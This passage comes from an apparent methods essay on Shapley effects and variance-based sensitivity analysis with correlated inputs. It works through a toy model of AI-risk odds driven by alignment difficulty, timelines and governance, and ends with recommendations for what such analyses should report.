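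The correlation between D and S doesn't determine how much the driver matters, because different loadings can have the same product:

| Loading on D | Loading on S | Z | Remainder of D | Remainder of S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.209 |
| 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.577 | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.209 |
| 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.237 | 0.020 | 0.209 |

In the last row, the remainder of D ranks above governance. If an expert gives only the correlation of 0.6, any of the three rows could apply.

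The correlation may instead arise because short timelines themselves make alignment harder, with no common driver. The asymmetric rule then puts S first and gives it 0.517 and D 0.274, so timelines outrank difficulty. The cause of the correlation also matters for policy. If it is a common driver, delaying advanced AI by one standard deviation without changing the driver multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5) = 0.61. If timelines act on difficulty directly, the same delay also lowers D by 0.6 on average and multiplies the odds by e^(−1.1) = 0.33. D, S and G have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no variance-based measure can tell them apart without an assumption about causes.

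### Conclusions that survive

The most robust conclusion is that alignment difficulty is the best single input to study. Its first-order index is higher than that of timelines at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, and higher than that of governance whenever the correlation is above −0.6. First-order indices don't depend on which other inputs are included or on which input causes which. Changing the output from log-odds to odds changes their values but not their order. If a common driver accounts for the whole correlation of 0.6, learning the driver can explain no more variance than learning alignment difficulty, whatever the loadings are.

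At a correlation of 0.6, D and S together account for 79% of the variance of the log-odds and governance for 21%, whether or not the analyst lists Z or a duplicate of D as part of the group, and whichever causes the analyst puts first. Their combined share does change with the correlation. It is 72% at zero and 57% at −0.6, and it falls below that of governance when the correlation is under −0.76.

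Difficulty ranks above timelines in every treatment except the one in which timelines cause difficulty and are credited for that influence. The order of timelines and governance depends on the correlation, the measure, the scale of the output and the list of inputs, so the analysis doesn't settle it for this model.

These conclusions depend on the invented coefficients, which need to be varied just as the correlation does. For example, raising the coefficient of S from 0.5 to 0.7 would make timelines and governance tie when the inputs are uncorrelated.

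### What to report

For a model with correlated inputs, a single column of Shapley effects leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. A useful report would contain the following:

- The Shapley effects over a range of correlations, with the output variance beside them and the correlations at which the ranking changes. Iooss and Prieur plot the effects in their linear examples against every correlation from −1 to 1. When the inputs fall into independent groups and the model is a sum over the groups, repeating the calculation is cheap. In a nuclear safety study with twelve normal inputs in two independent groups of six, Broto and colleagues needed 128 conditional variances instead of 4,096.
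- The effect of each group of inputs that share a driver. Here that is 0.791 for difficulty and timelines together and 0.209 for governance, at a correlation of 0.6.
- First-order indices for anyone deciding what to research, and the closed indices of pairs if there is money for more than one study.
- PME beside the Shapley effects, to show which inputs owe their share to correlation.
- The structure behind the numbers, which includes the full list of inputs, any common driver and its loadings, the assumed direction of cause and effect, and the scale of the output. Without it, nobody could tell whether a share of 0.205 for timelines and a share of 0.293 come from different beliefs about AI or from the same beliefs with a different list.
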